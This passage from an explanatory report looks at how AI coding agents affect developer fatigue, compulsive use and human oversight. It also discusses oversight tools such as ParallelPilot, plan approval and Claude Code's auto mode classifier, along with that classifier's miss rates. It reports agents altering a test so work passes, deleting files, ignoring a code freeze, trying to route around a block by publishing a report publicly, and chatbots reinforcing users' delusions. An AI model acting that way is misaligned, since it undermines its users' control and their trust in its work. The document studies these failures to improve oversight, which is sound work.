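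No such repetition appears to have been published by October 2026. Exame was still relying on the March figures that month, and noted that the researchers don't know whether brain fry will last or fade as people adapt. Others have overstated the result. The scoping review *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* says that 14% of 1,488 AI users complained of headaches, brain fog, slowed decisions and buzzing. In fact, 14% of the AI users answered yes to one general question, and some people described the feeling in those words. The Work Forward, whose writer is a senior adviser to BCG, reports the figure as 14% of US workers.

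### Eight months inside a technology company

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI changed the working days of employees at a US technology company with about 200 staff. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that they observed on site two days a week. Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that she also conducted more than 40 interviews and started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work. The researchers published early findings in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026.

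Employees worked faster and did more, often without anyone asking them to. They took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, filling former breaks with work. They also multitasked more. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, and some ran several agents at once.

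Ye was most surprised by the difference between how people felt in the moment and how they felt about their work overall. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and being able to do more. Looking back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. The timing of a survey may therefore affect its result. Ruth might sincerely report a light workload just after an agent finishes a feature, and exhaustion on Friday evening.

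Ye also described how voluntary effort could become compulsory. When people can do more, they produce more. Managers start to expect the extra output, and employees then have to do still more to stand out.

Months of observation can reveal habits that people wouldn't think to mention in a survey, such as prompting over lunch. But the study covered only one company, with no similar company without AI for comparison, and technology firms often widen people's jobs for other reasons. The study also doesn't show how much more tired people became. Rogelberg writes that the heavier workload led to more burnout and made the company less efficient in the long run, but eight months is too short to establish a long-run loss. Ye made the more careful claim that constant switching and less recovery can impair judgement over time.

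### Wiped out by eleven

Simon Willison had doubted that he could review the work of several agents at once. In February, Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he often had two or three projects running in parallel and got a lot done, but that his mental energy for the day was almost gone after an hour or two. He gave a similar account in April in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026), saying that he could set four agents to work on four problems and "by like 11 AM, I am wiped out for the day".

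Willison doesn't seem to blame the switching. In the same conversation he said that interruptions disrupt him much less than they used to, because he needs only two minutes now and then to tell an agent what to do next. The decisions may be the tiring part. He said that using agents well drew on all of his 25 years of experience, and he estimated that he no longer types about 95% of the code he produces. He therefore uses his judgement as much as ever, but with much less typing between decisions.

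But he also does far more than before. He said he can produce 10,000 lines of code in a day, and he often builds three versions of a feature to compare them. By eleven o'clock he may have finished what used to be a full day's work. Hard Fork mentions another engineer who felt he had just had his most productive quarter ever and had never been so drained. Neither account can show whether supervising agents is unusually tiring or whether these people simply did too much. Lost sleep is another possible cause for those who stay up late to start more agents.

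### Agents or simply more work

An agent could make each hour of work more tiring but each task less tiring. Suppose writing code by hand adds one unit to Ruth's fatigue every hour, and each task takes her two hours. With agents, a task takes her one hour and adds one and a half units instead of two.

| Ruth's day | Hours | Tasks finished | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8 | 4 | 8 units |
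| With agents, same tasks | 4 | 4 | 6 units |
| With agents, full day | 8 | 8 | 12 units |

She is less tired than she used to be if she goes home after four tasks, but more tired if she works a full day, because each hour is harder and she has used the time she saved to do more. These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that fatigue grows steadily. It probably grows faster late in the day, which would make the full day with agents even more tiring.

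The table could explain why 72% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required, while many found supervising agents very demanding. Ruth could truthfully give both answers. But the survey didn't measure fatigue by the hour or by the task, so it can't confirm this explanation.

The BCG survey can't separate the causes of strain either. Bedard named two on Hard Fork, overseeing AI tools and more intense work. Help Net Security reports that employees whose workload had grown because of AI also felt more strain. The two causes often affect the same people, since someone with more AI output to check usually has more work. To isolate the effect of oversight, researchers would have to compare people with the same hours and workload.

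An experiment could better show whether agents make each hour of work more tiring or lead people to do more work. Researchers could give developers the same set tasks and randomly decide on which days they work by hand, with one agent or with several. At fixed times, they would test everyone's attention with a short exercise unrelated to programming, so that the result didn't depend on how people feel about AI. If developers did worse after two hours with agents than after two hours by hand, agents would be making each hour more tiring. If they did no worse at any hour, but were exhausted on days when they could take on as many tasks and hours as they liked, the extra work would be the cause.

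The researchers would also need to study days on which developers review colleagues' code, with as many decisions and interruptions as on the agent days. If those days were just as tiring, the cause would be reviewing code, regardless of who or what wrote it.

Worry is another possible cause. Kevin Roose, a host of Hard Fork, suggested that much of the exhaustion comes from fear of losing one's job to AI. Bedard replied that in her experience the people who are afraid usually don't supervise AI heavily. The experiment could test this too, because a developer tired from worry should be about as tired on days without agents.

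## Compulsive use and lost sleep among heavy users

Some heavy users of agents say they keep working even when they are exhausted, often late into the night. Use is compulsive when people continue past the point where they meant to stop, despite knowing that it harms them. An example is someone who meant to stop at ten but is still prompting at one, knowing from last week how useless they will be the next day. Working until one as planned doesn't meet this definition.

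### What heavy users describe

Armin Ronacher, the programmer who cut back on parallel agents because he couldn't review their work, recalls in *Agent Psychosis* (2026) that he "did not sleep" when a friend got him hooked on Claude. He spent two months prompting it excessively and felt great about what he built. Then he realised that he hardly used many of the tools, and that some didn't work as he had expected.

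Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, created Gas Town, a program for running many agents at once. In his essay *The AI Vampire*, as reported in LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), he says he finds the work "genuinely addictive" and suddenly falls asleep after long sessions. *Toxic Flow*, a blog article that collects such accounts, describes his practised escape plan for getting his computer closed by two in the morning, which involves running from the room with his ears covered. He may be exaggerating for comic effect, but if he isn't, he is struggling to control his behaviour, a problem only implied in most of the other accounts.

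Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, kept composing prompts in his head after he went to bed. Rumage (2026), in *AI Is Frying Developers’ Brains. Here Are Some Ways to Fix It*, reports that his sleeplessness lasted for months and that he eventually saw a doctor about it.

Some users mostly describe unease. The Indian Express' *Sorry, Mom. You’re chatting with an AI agent, not your son* reports that Tejas Bhakta, who uses agents to run two companies, feels "angst" when none of his agents is running. It also describes another founder, Sky Yang, who left a Chinese New Year party early because he worried that an agent might be malfunctioning. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who "felt withdrawal" when the computer that ran his agent went offline for six hours.

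Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the podcast No Priors that he was often in a "state of AI psychosis", by which he meant a constant effort to find out what agents could do. He found the work extremely rewarding, but he was also extremely nervous about not being at the forefront. Whenever he was waiting for one agent, he felt he should be giving tasks to others, which he called very stressful. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reports that Karpathy noticed in December that he was delegating 80% of his code, up from 20%.

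Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, which invests in new technology companies. Observer's *Y Combinator CEO Garry Tan Says A.I. Is Changing Who Gets Into YC* (2026) reports that he sleeps about four hours a night and gets up early to check on his agents for a couple of hours before eight or nine hours of meetings. Rumage reports that he has ten agents working on three projects.

These people lose sleep in different ways. Tan gets up early to work, while Rousseau lay awake when he wanted to sleep. Wes McKinney, who created the data analysis library pandas, wakes at about five with ideas for his agents and gives up on going back to sleep. *Agentphasic sleep*, a newsletter article, reports that he has lost two of his usual seven or eight hours of sleep because of agents. A rule about closing the laptop at ten might have helped Ronacher, but it probably wouldn't have helped Rousseau, who was already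 in bed.

### How far to trust the accounts

People who publish such accounts are not a representative sample of agent users, because developers who use agents and sleep well have little reason to write about it. Even among enthusiasts, the effects vary. Alon Sabi, one of the developers LeadDev interviewed, goes to bed later because he is excited about his projects, but he also takes more walks, since he can plan the next step in his head instead of typing.

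Some of the best-known heavy users are far from typical. Tan spends between $100,000 and $200,000 a year on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies bill for. He calls this "a crazy privilege", according to Hindustan Times' *Y Combinator CEO lets AI agent read 20 years of therapy notes*. He also invests in companies that build with AI, and Yegge has his own agent software to promote, so both have reasons to make agents sound irresistible.

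Founders boasted about sleeping little long before they had AI agents. Tan worked such long hours at his first startup in the 2000s that he took medication to stay awake, so agents can't be the only reason for his short nights. He also said that he and a third of the chief executives he knew had "cyber psychosis". DevStyleR reports this as a joke. *Your CEO is suffering from AI psychosis*, a polemic against executives' enthusiasm for agents, mentions that Tan's assistant also called it a joke, but doesn't accept that explanation.

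Accounts can also become exaggerated when others repeat them. *Toxic Flow* states that Karpathy spends 16 hours a day giving orders to agents. In the interview, the host, Sarah Guo, mentioned the 16 hours, recalling something he had once told her at the office. *Toxic Flow* also describes him as "extremely nervous" about leaving tokens unused. He did say that leftover tokens made him nervous, but he said "extremely nervous" about falling behind.

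### Surveys and late-night commits

In a Syntax survey of nearly 1,300 developers, 46% said they regularly worked past the point where they had meant to stop, and 58% of that group reported worse sleep. About 27% of the whole sample therefore had both problems. The 58% would be more informative alongside the share of people who stop on time but also sleep worse, because if that share were 50%, working late would explain very little of the worse sleep.

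Coddy, a company that teaches programming, reports from its own survey that a similar share of developers, 43%, had kept coding with AI after hours when they had planned to stop. To keep working, 36% had delayed or skipped a break or time off, 32% sleep and 28% a meal. Among users of OpenAI's Codex, 62% had worked past their planned stop, compared with 36% of GitHub Copilot users. That gap could come from the products or from the kind of people who choose them.

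The two surveys' results look similar but aren't directly comparable, because Syntax asked about a regular habit, while a single late evening could be enough for a yes in Coddy's. "Delayed sleep" could also mean going to bed ten minutes late or not at all. Recruitment matters even more than wording. Unless the researchers chose people at random, developers who can't stop are more likely to answer a survey about compulsive use, and neither 43% nor 46% would be a fair estimate for the profession. Programmers also worked past bedtime before they had agents, so a survey needs a figure from that time to show whether agents made it more common.

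Work records avoid part of this problem because nobody has to volunteer a complaint. LeadDev reports that the analytics firm Multitudes tracked over 500 developers and found that those using AI made 19.6% more commits (saved, timestamped sets of changes) outside their usual hours. If AI raised their commits during usual hours by the same proportion, the share made outside those hours would not have grown. An agent can also make commits while its user is asleep, as in the overnight loops that Osmani recommends.

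LeadDev also cites ActivTrak, whose software records what employees do on their computers. In its data on 163,638 employees from 2023 to 2025, AI users' productive hours rose by 46% on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays. These increases may amount to little time, since someone who used to work 30 minutes on a Saturday would now work 44. Most of these people were not programmers, and their time spent on messaging rose by 145%. That rise is hard to explain by a compulsion to prompt, and people may have had more work.

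### Enthusiasm, overwork, compulsion, addiction and psychosis

Ruth could be at her laptop at one in the morning for very different reasons:

| Condition | Ruth's situation | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm | She is building a game for her family and stops when she has had enough | She is in control and it does her little harm |
| Overwork | The shop needs the refund button by Friday | She would gladly stop if the deadline moved |
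| Compulsive use | She meant to stop at ten, as she did last night, and knows she will regret it | She acts against her own intention |
| Behavioural addiction | For a year, agents have pushed aside her friends, sleep and other work, and her attempts to cut down have failed | The loss of control lasts and seriously damages her life |
| Psychosis | She is certain that the agents are sending her secret messages, and nothing can persuade her otherwise | She has lost contact with reality |

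The same person can move between these conditions. For example, a deadline can start a run of late nights that continues after it has passed. But each condition calls for a different response. Treating Ruth for addiction would not help if her employer had given her 70 hours of work a week.

The World Health Organization's classification of diseases lists two behavioural addictions, gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Clinicians diagnosing gaming disorder look for impaired control over gaming, a growing tendency to put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continued gaming despite harm. The pattern must cause marked distress or significant impairment, for example at work or in the family, and normally last at least 12 months. Agent use would have to meet a similar standard to count as an addiction in more than the casual sense of being hard to put down. Robert Glatter, an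 emergency physician quoted in *Toxic Flow*, likewise looks for distress, impaired control and a decline in functioning, regardless of hours spent.

A clinician would also need to rule out other explanations. During a manic episode, people can feel elated, start many projects and sleep three hours without feeling tired. An anxiety disorder or a stimulant could also keep someone awake. The clinician would ask whether Ruth feels rested after a short night, whether her mood is unusual for her, and whether any of this changes when she spends a week away from agents.

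The published accounts don't answer most of these questions. Ronacher describes two months of excess that he later looked back on critically. Yegge's escape plan suggests impaired control, but if it works every night, he still has some control. Doug Sims, a software engineer at Paramount, told LeadDev that he had a normal social life until sometime last year and that his weekends now "just disappear" into side projects. That sounds like he is giving the projects growing priority, though he also enjoys them and expects the ill effects to ease as the excitement fades.

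Harm may also be harder to recognise than in gambling, where people can see the money they lose. A developer who prompts all night may finish useful work and earn praise for it, and the harm may show up only at home or in work that somebody else has to repair.

*Toxic Flow* argues that clinicians now take the problem seriously. It mentions a scale for dependence on generative AI, tested on 1,223 people, and a study of 412 people that linked dependence on AI with burnout. But this research concerns AI use in general, not people who supervise agents. Ruth might score as dependent on a questionnaire written for people who chat with AI in their free time, because her job requires her to think about AI all day. The findings therefore don't show how likely agent users are to become addicted.

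Rumage explains that "AI psychosis" usually refers to chatbot users losing touch with reality, often because the chatbot validates their false beliefs. *Toxic Flow* describes a published case of a 26-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who developed delusions while immersed in conversations with a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot's replies encouraged the delusions. Karpathy, however, used the term for being absorbed, excited and nervous, and described no delusions.

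Ronacher uses the word in a sense closer to the usual one. He worries about groups of enthusiasts who praise one another's projects until they believe in software that looks absurd to an outsider. Agents can reinforce this belief by going along with whatever their users want. Still, someone who overrates a program is usually mistaken rather than deluded. Ronacher changed his mind about his own tools when he noticed he wasn't using them, and a person with a delusion would not have given it up so easily.

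### Unpredictable rewards

Yegge and Rousseau compare prompting to playing a slot machine, because the user can't tell whether the agent will produce something brilliant or make a mess. Psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule, in which a reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts. People and animals on such schedules tend to keep trying even after the rewards stop, because a run of failures feels normal.

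Suppose each prompt has a one in four chance of giving Ruth a result that delights her. Six prompts in a row will all disappoint her about 18% of the time (0.75⁶), so six failures are no reason to expect less from the seventh. She would give up on a vending machine much sooner, because vending machines usually work and a few failures suggest that one is broken.

*Toxic Flow* argues that the comparison with gambling is more than a metaphor because at least six sources made it independently. But programmers read one another's posts, so the sources may have influenced each other, and their agreement doesn't show that agent use and gambling share a mechanism. Several of the sources also attribute the effect to dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards, but feeling excited doesn't show that dopamine is the cause.

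*Toxic Flow* adds that four agents are like four slot machines, so the rewards hardly ever stop. This weakens its argument that unpredictable rewards hook users, because Ruth's rewards become more predictable as she runs more agents. If each agent has a 25% chance of delighting her in a given round, at least one of four will do so in 68% of rounds, and at least one of ten in 94%.

Skill also makes no difference to what a slot machine pays out, whereas a better instruction often gets a better result from an agent. Karpathy said that when something fails, it feels like a "skill issue", and Guo thought agents were addictive because users got better at using them. On this view, agents are more like a difficult game or a musical instrument than a slot machine. People would want another try under either explanation, but if Guo is right, the pull should weaken once they stop improving.

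Programming by hand offered unpredictable rewards too, since a bug might take three attempts to fix or thirty. With agents, the rewards may simply come more often. Sims always stayed up late when he felt he was onto something new, and now he feels that way every day.

### Starts that cost almost nothing

A simpler explanation is that agents have removed the moments when people used to stop. A programmer who got stuck at eleven at night would go to bed. Bhavin Sheth, who founded a software company, told LeadDev that he used to stop when he got stuck and now just keeps moving, and Rebecca Koniahgari, a technical lead, made a similar point to the publication. Every problem now has an immediate next step, so a session continues until the user decides to end it, which is harder when things are going well.

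Chepurin and Turner (2026) add in *AI-assisted engineers are burning out, is this fine?* that when trying a new idea takes only a prompt, users may go past a sensible stopping point before they notice how long they have been exploring. Unfinished projects pile up as a result, giving them more reasons to go back to the keyboard.

Chepurin and Turner, who work at a software consultancy, also suspect that finishing a task feels less satisfying than it did before agents. They imagine two programmers who are each given a four-hour task. Ben writes the code himself and goes to lunch satisfied. Alice has an agent write it and finishes in two hours, but it came too easily to feel like an achievement, so she starts another task. This differs from the slot machine explanation because Alice continues for lack of a reward. It would fit the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who enjoyed coding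 more with agents but were less satisfied with their work. Nobody has tested whether those developers also work later.

### Unused quota

Many users pay a fixed monthly price for a limited amount of agent work and lose whatever they don't use. Karpathy feels nervous when he has some of his allowance left. He felt the same way during his PhD when his GPUs sat idle.

Once a subscription is paid for, the fee is irrelevant to whether more tasks are worth running, even though using up the quota feels thrifty. Suppose Ruth pays $200 a month and uses 60% of her allowance, which seems to waste $80. To use the rest, she gives her agents ten more tasks, each of which takes her half an hour to review. At $60 an hour, the reviews take $300 worth of her time. The extra tasks are worthwhile only if their results are worth more than that.

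Usage limits that reset during the day can also disturb sleep. *Agentphasic sleep* describes a user who arranged his nights around the five-hour reset of his Claude subscription, napping when his tokens ran out and returning to his desk when he had more. But limits can also help users stop for the night. The developer Dev Shah posted, presumably half joking, that only hitting his limits could get him to sleep.

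A rumour that access will end may have a stronger effect. *Toxic Flow* reports that in July 2026 a developer worked through the night because he thought he was about to lose access to one of Anthropic's models. He ended up in hospital with symptoms of stress, hours before Anthropic extended the deadline.

### Rivals and employers

Some people keep going because they are afraid of falling behind. Will Laverty, an 18-year-old engineer at a startup, runs his agents around the clock and asked a reporter from The Indian Express how else he could be as successful as the people around him. That fear can be realistic, since founders who want Tan's money have good reason to produce a lot of code. Tan says that in some groups of companies Y Combinator has funded, about half produce 10,000 to 20,000 lines a day, and that he cares less about applicants' universities than about the code they have published.

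If Ruth works late because her rivals do, she may be responding sensibly to a bad situation. Her extra hours then push her rivals to work even later, and they all end up more tired without getting ahead. Yegge regrets helping set unrealistic standards for the industry. People can overwork this way without an addictive product, as lawyers and bankers did long before agents existed.

Employers can make the pressure explicit. According to Rumage, some technology companies rank developers by how many tokens they use, and the developers compete for perks and prestige. A high token count may be a sign that a developer has learned to use agents well, which is presumably what these employers want to encourage, but developers can also easily raise their count by wasting tokens.

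Ronacher describes an agent that translated an entire library, MiniJinja, into another programming language with only 2.2 million tokens, because the work was well prepared. Loops that restart an agent from scratch each time use far more tokens, he writes, because the agent has to read everything again. A ranking by tokens would therefore put the loop's owner above the person who prepared the work, and it would reward Ruth for starting a pointless session before bed. It is unclear how many employers use such rankings, so they may explain the behaviour of only a few developers and none of the founders, who set their own hours.

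### Felt and measured productivity

People who work late with agents often say they have never got so much done, which may make the lost sleep seem worthwhile. Ronacher describes watching someone run a tenth parallel session at three in the morning while claiming record productivity, and doubts the claim.

Developers have misjudged their own speed before. In a 2025 trial by METR, which tests AI models, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

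The trial is out of date as a measure of speed because it tested the tools of early 2025. In a 2026 update, METR considered it likely that AI now made developers faster, but it couldn't tell from its newer data by how much. Many developers had avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were probably missing. Their reluctance could be a sign of dependence or a sensible preference for a tool that saves work. The first trial still shows that developers can be wrong about whether a tool is saving them time.

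Newer evidence suggests that activity exaggerates output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. At those rates, each release would involve more than twice as much activity as before. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller. Releases may also have become larger, or some of the activity may have gone into private tools that are never released. But someone who judges a night's work by the amount of code will feel far more productive than someone who counts what reached customers.

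Long hours inflate the impression further. *Toxic Flow* quotes a commenter's theory that people who get ten times the results from AI are putting in ten times the time. Nobody with a full-time job could multiply their hours by ten, but a smaller version is plausible. If Ruth used to finish four tasks in an eight-hour day and now finishes 14 in a 14-hour day, her daily output has risen 3.5-fold. Her hourly output has only doubled, and the rest of the gain comes from working six more hours.

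Those hours also make the next day less productive. If Ruth works two hours past midnight and is then 25% less productive for eight hours, she loses the two hours she gained. She probably won't notice the loss, because she can see the features she finished at night, but the slow morning afterwards seems ordinary.

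## What helps users keep oversight and stay well

Some remedies help users keep track of sessions, and others help them stop harmful actions, catch faulty results or avoid exhaustion. Closing her laptop at ten would help Ruth sleep, for example, but it wouldn't have shown her that an agent had altered the payment test. Researchers have tested several designs for tracking agents and judging their actions. Most advice on hours and workload comes from other kinds of work.

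### A dashboard for parallel sessions

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot for developers who lose track of their agent sessions. Before work starts, it proposes which tasks can run side by side and warns if two would change the same file. While the agents work, it keeps a log of each session and shows a card for each task. The card turns yellow and blinks when an agent has a question.

In August 2026, 16 developers tried ParallelPilot in a comparison with two sessions. In each session, they had 20 minutes to get agents through six small tasks on an unfinished dating or shopping app. They used ParallelPilot with GitHub Copilot in one session and Copilot alone in the other. Half started with ParallelPilot.

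| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

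With ParallelPilot, developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and found tracking agents much easier. The gains in control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant. With 16 people, the experiment could have missed a small improvement, but probably not one as large as the improvement in noticing. Asked which setup made the agents' work easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

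The 63% gain applies only to producing changes, because nobody had to review or merge code. At these rates, a task took about 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 with it. If each task had also needed ten minutes of review, the totals would have been 13.7 and 12.2 minutes, a gain of only about 12%. However, the logs might help more over a full day, because people forget little in 20 minutes.

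The experiment can't show which part of the tool helped, but better planning may explain much of the gain. Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they worked without it, for example by asking which tasks would change the same files.

### More oversight or more agents

ParallelPilot could have saved Ruth's invoice agent most of its eleven-minute wait. It would also have marked the checkout task as completed and prompted her to inspect the result, but she would still have had to open the diff and understand it.

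Some developers said ParallelPilot made them less likely to check on their agents. Switching between windows had reminded them what each agent was doing, and they did this less when they had an overview. One was "less likely to ask follow-up questions" or inspect the work deeply. Another, who preferred working without the tool, feared giving up control and reported "not thinking as hard".

Whether such a tool improves oversight depends on how users use the effort it saves. The developers expected to be comfortable supervising four agents with it and 2.6 without it. If Ruth goes from two sessions to four and halves her review of each, she will know the state of every session but less about the code in each one. The experiment can't show how people would use that effort at work, because the developers only had to finish tasks, not judge the results.

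### Approving plans instead of actions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen used approval prompts, 16 let users limit what an agent could reach, and 14 let users write rules for it. These rules usually sit in a text file that the agent reads, which Wang and colleagues consider "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Lemkin's code freeze, which the Replit agent ignored, was also a written instruction.

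Approving a plan lets Ruth judge the whole approach with one decision instead of fifty. But she no longer sees how the agent carries out each step. No experiment appears to have tested whether people who approve plans prevent more harm than people who approve single actions.

Checking during a run lets users see some of the agent's work before it finishes. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster when the agent paused for checks at calculated points than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the pauses.

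Suppose an agent works for an hour and makes an error at a random moment that spoils everything after it. If the user checks only at the end, the error wastes 30 minutes of the agent's work on average. Checking every 20 minutes reduces that to ten. If each of the two extra checks takes 3 minutes, they save time on average when the chance of such an error is above 30% (6 minutes of checking divided by 20 minutes saved). Zhou and colleagues designed their method for agents that failed often, citing success rates of 30% to 60% for older models. A more reliable agent should need fewer checks.

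### Showing consequences

Even a careful reader can't judge some requests from the approval prompt alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The prompt doesn't show that the agent filled this file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

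Their alternative repeats the user's original restriction and states what the file contains. Eighty unpaid volunteers tested it, each using one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
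| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The advantage of showing consequences rather than a full log is less certain, since the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Showing consequences made no difference when the harm depended on several linked steps: participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

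Prompts like these would suit a few important decisions. They take about twice as long to judge as a short description, and hundreds of them could still cause approval fatigue. The display also shows a summary before the individual steps. Hossain and colleagues let users open the evidence behind the summary, but a user who trusts a wrong summary may never look.

### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox is an environment where an agent can work freely but can't reach anything outside. It protects Ruth even when she is tired, because it doesn't depend on her noticing problems. But she doesn't see what happens inside and reviews only what comes out, so the sandbox doesn't protect against faulty work such as a refund button that pays the wrong people.

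The drawback of isolating an agent is maintenance. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs setting up, and that work requiring the internet or the user's own computer breaks the isolation. Users then tend to loosen the restrictions. Wang and colleagues found that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's access and that no product had a systematic way to narrow it again.

Undo helps in a similar way, by making damage easy to repair. A project's version history can restore any file it contains, but Ruth's sample invoices weren't in it. It can't recall an email or recover a refund from a customer's bank either. The user also has to notice the damage while the old version still exists.

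### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode hands most of Claude Code's approval decisions to a second model, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous or outside the user's instructions. Anthropic introduced it as a preview in March 2026. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

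In auto mode, the user no longer has to look at an action before it runs. The session still lists the agent's commands and edits, but someone who leaves it running will see them only afterwards. Auto mode doesn't screen some actions, including reading files and editing anything in the project folder. It would have screened the command that deleted Ruth's sample invoices, but it would have let the agent alter the payment test.

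Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% unnecessarily |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |

The last test is closest to Ruth's situation, but it had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a pull request's history.

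These misses support Wang and colleagues' argument that a model can't reliably infer permissions the user never stated. They wrote in April that no product relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto mode now nearly does, although users can still set their own rules.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, another model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

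When users get fewer prompts, they may run more agents. Among business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer whose agent worked from ten at night until five in the morning and produced three pull requests. Another engineer had started 2,425 sessions since December, but auto mode didn't exist for the first few months of that period.

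Running more agents can cancel the safety gained from auto mode. If Ruth would miss 86% of dangerous commands, as the paid testers did, and auto mode misses 17%, she could run about five times as many agents before the same number of dangerous commands got through. If she would miss only half by reading carefully, she could run only about three times as many.

### Deliberate friction

Some designs slow users down so that they think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To trust or to think* (2021), in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. An AI suggested swaps, some of them wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion with an explanation straight away, while others had to make their own decision first, wait, or ask to see the suggestion.

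The delays and extra steps, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. That is a problem for agent companies, because annoyed customers can switch to auto-approve or to another product.

Mitchell and colleagues propose similar friction for agents. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval. Ruth could write down which orders qualify for a refund before opening the diff, which would take her a minute and might remind her of the limit on shipped orders. If she had to do this for every prompt, she would soon type anything to get past the question.

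They also suggest planting known errors in agents' work and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked similarly. In a workplace, though, planting errors is a form of surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to rate performance.

### Rotation, practice and training

Mitchell and colleagues' other proposals are meant to protect the person over a longer period. Employers could rotate people between tasks or between work with and without AI, enforce breaks, and divide long supervision jobs into shifts. They could also have experts regularly work unaided, and train them to recognise when their attention is fading. The paper doesn't test any of these measures, and what works for other monitoring jobs may not work for supervising agents.

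Rotation could reduce fatigue while increasing cognitive debt. If a colleague takes over Ruth's refund session at noon, he is less tired but doesn't know what she asked for or which parts of the code she doubted. Rotation probably suits routine checks better than a feature that takes a week to understand.

The evidence on learning suggests that practice without AI would help, but nobody knows how much a supervisor needs. One afternoon every two weeks would take 5% of Ruth's working time. It would make most sense to practise the skills she needs to judge the agents' work, such as finding the cause of a failed payment.

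Training people to notice their own fatigue has a weakness, because they have to judge it while tired. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. If Ruth sets the time of her break that morning, the break doesn't depend on how productive she feels.

### Limits on sessions and hours

Limiting how many sessions run at once addresses both lost oversight and fatigue. No experiment has established the right number of coding agents, so Ruth could start no new work while finished work is waiting for her review. She would then run more sessions when the results were easier to check. Some agents would sit idle, but that does less harm than accepting work she hasn't reviewed.

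Fixed review times let her check results without half-watching three other windows. She could review at ten and at two, with notifications off, and do the hard reviews at ten. The agents would have to wait for answers while she reviews. Waiting is safe for a paused coding session but not for one that can still act on live systems, so she should stop any such session before she starts reviewing.

A written goal helps when Ruth returns to a session. Several developers interviewed by Long and colleagues gave agents specifications with limits and success criteria, and seven kept files of decisions and results. One kept a file for each task with its plan, attempts, progress and remaining work. Ruth's note for the invoice session could be "Switch the live shop to the new component before Friday, when security fixes end", so anyone reading it would see that new layouts could wait.

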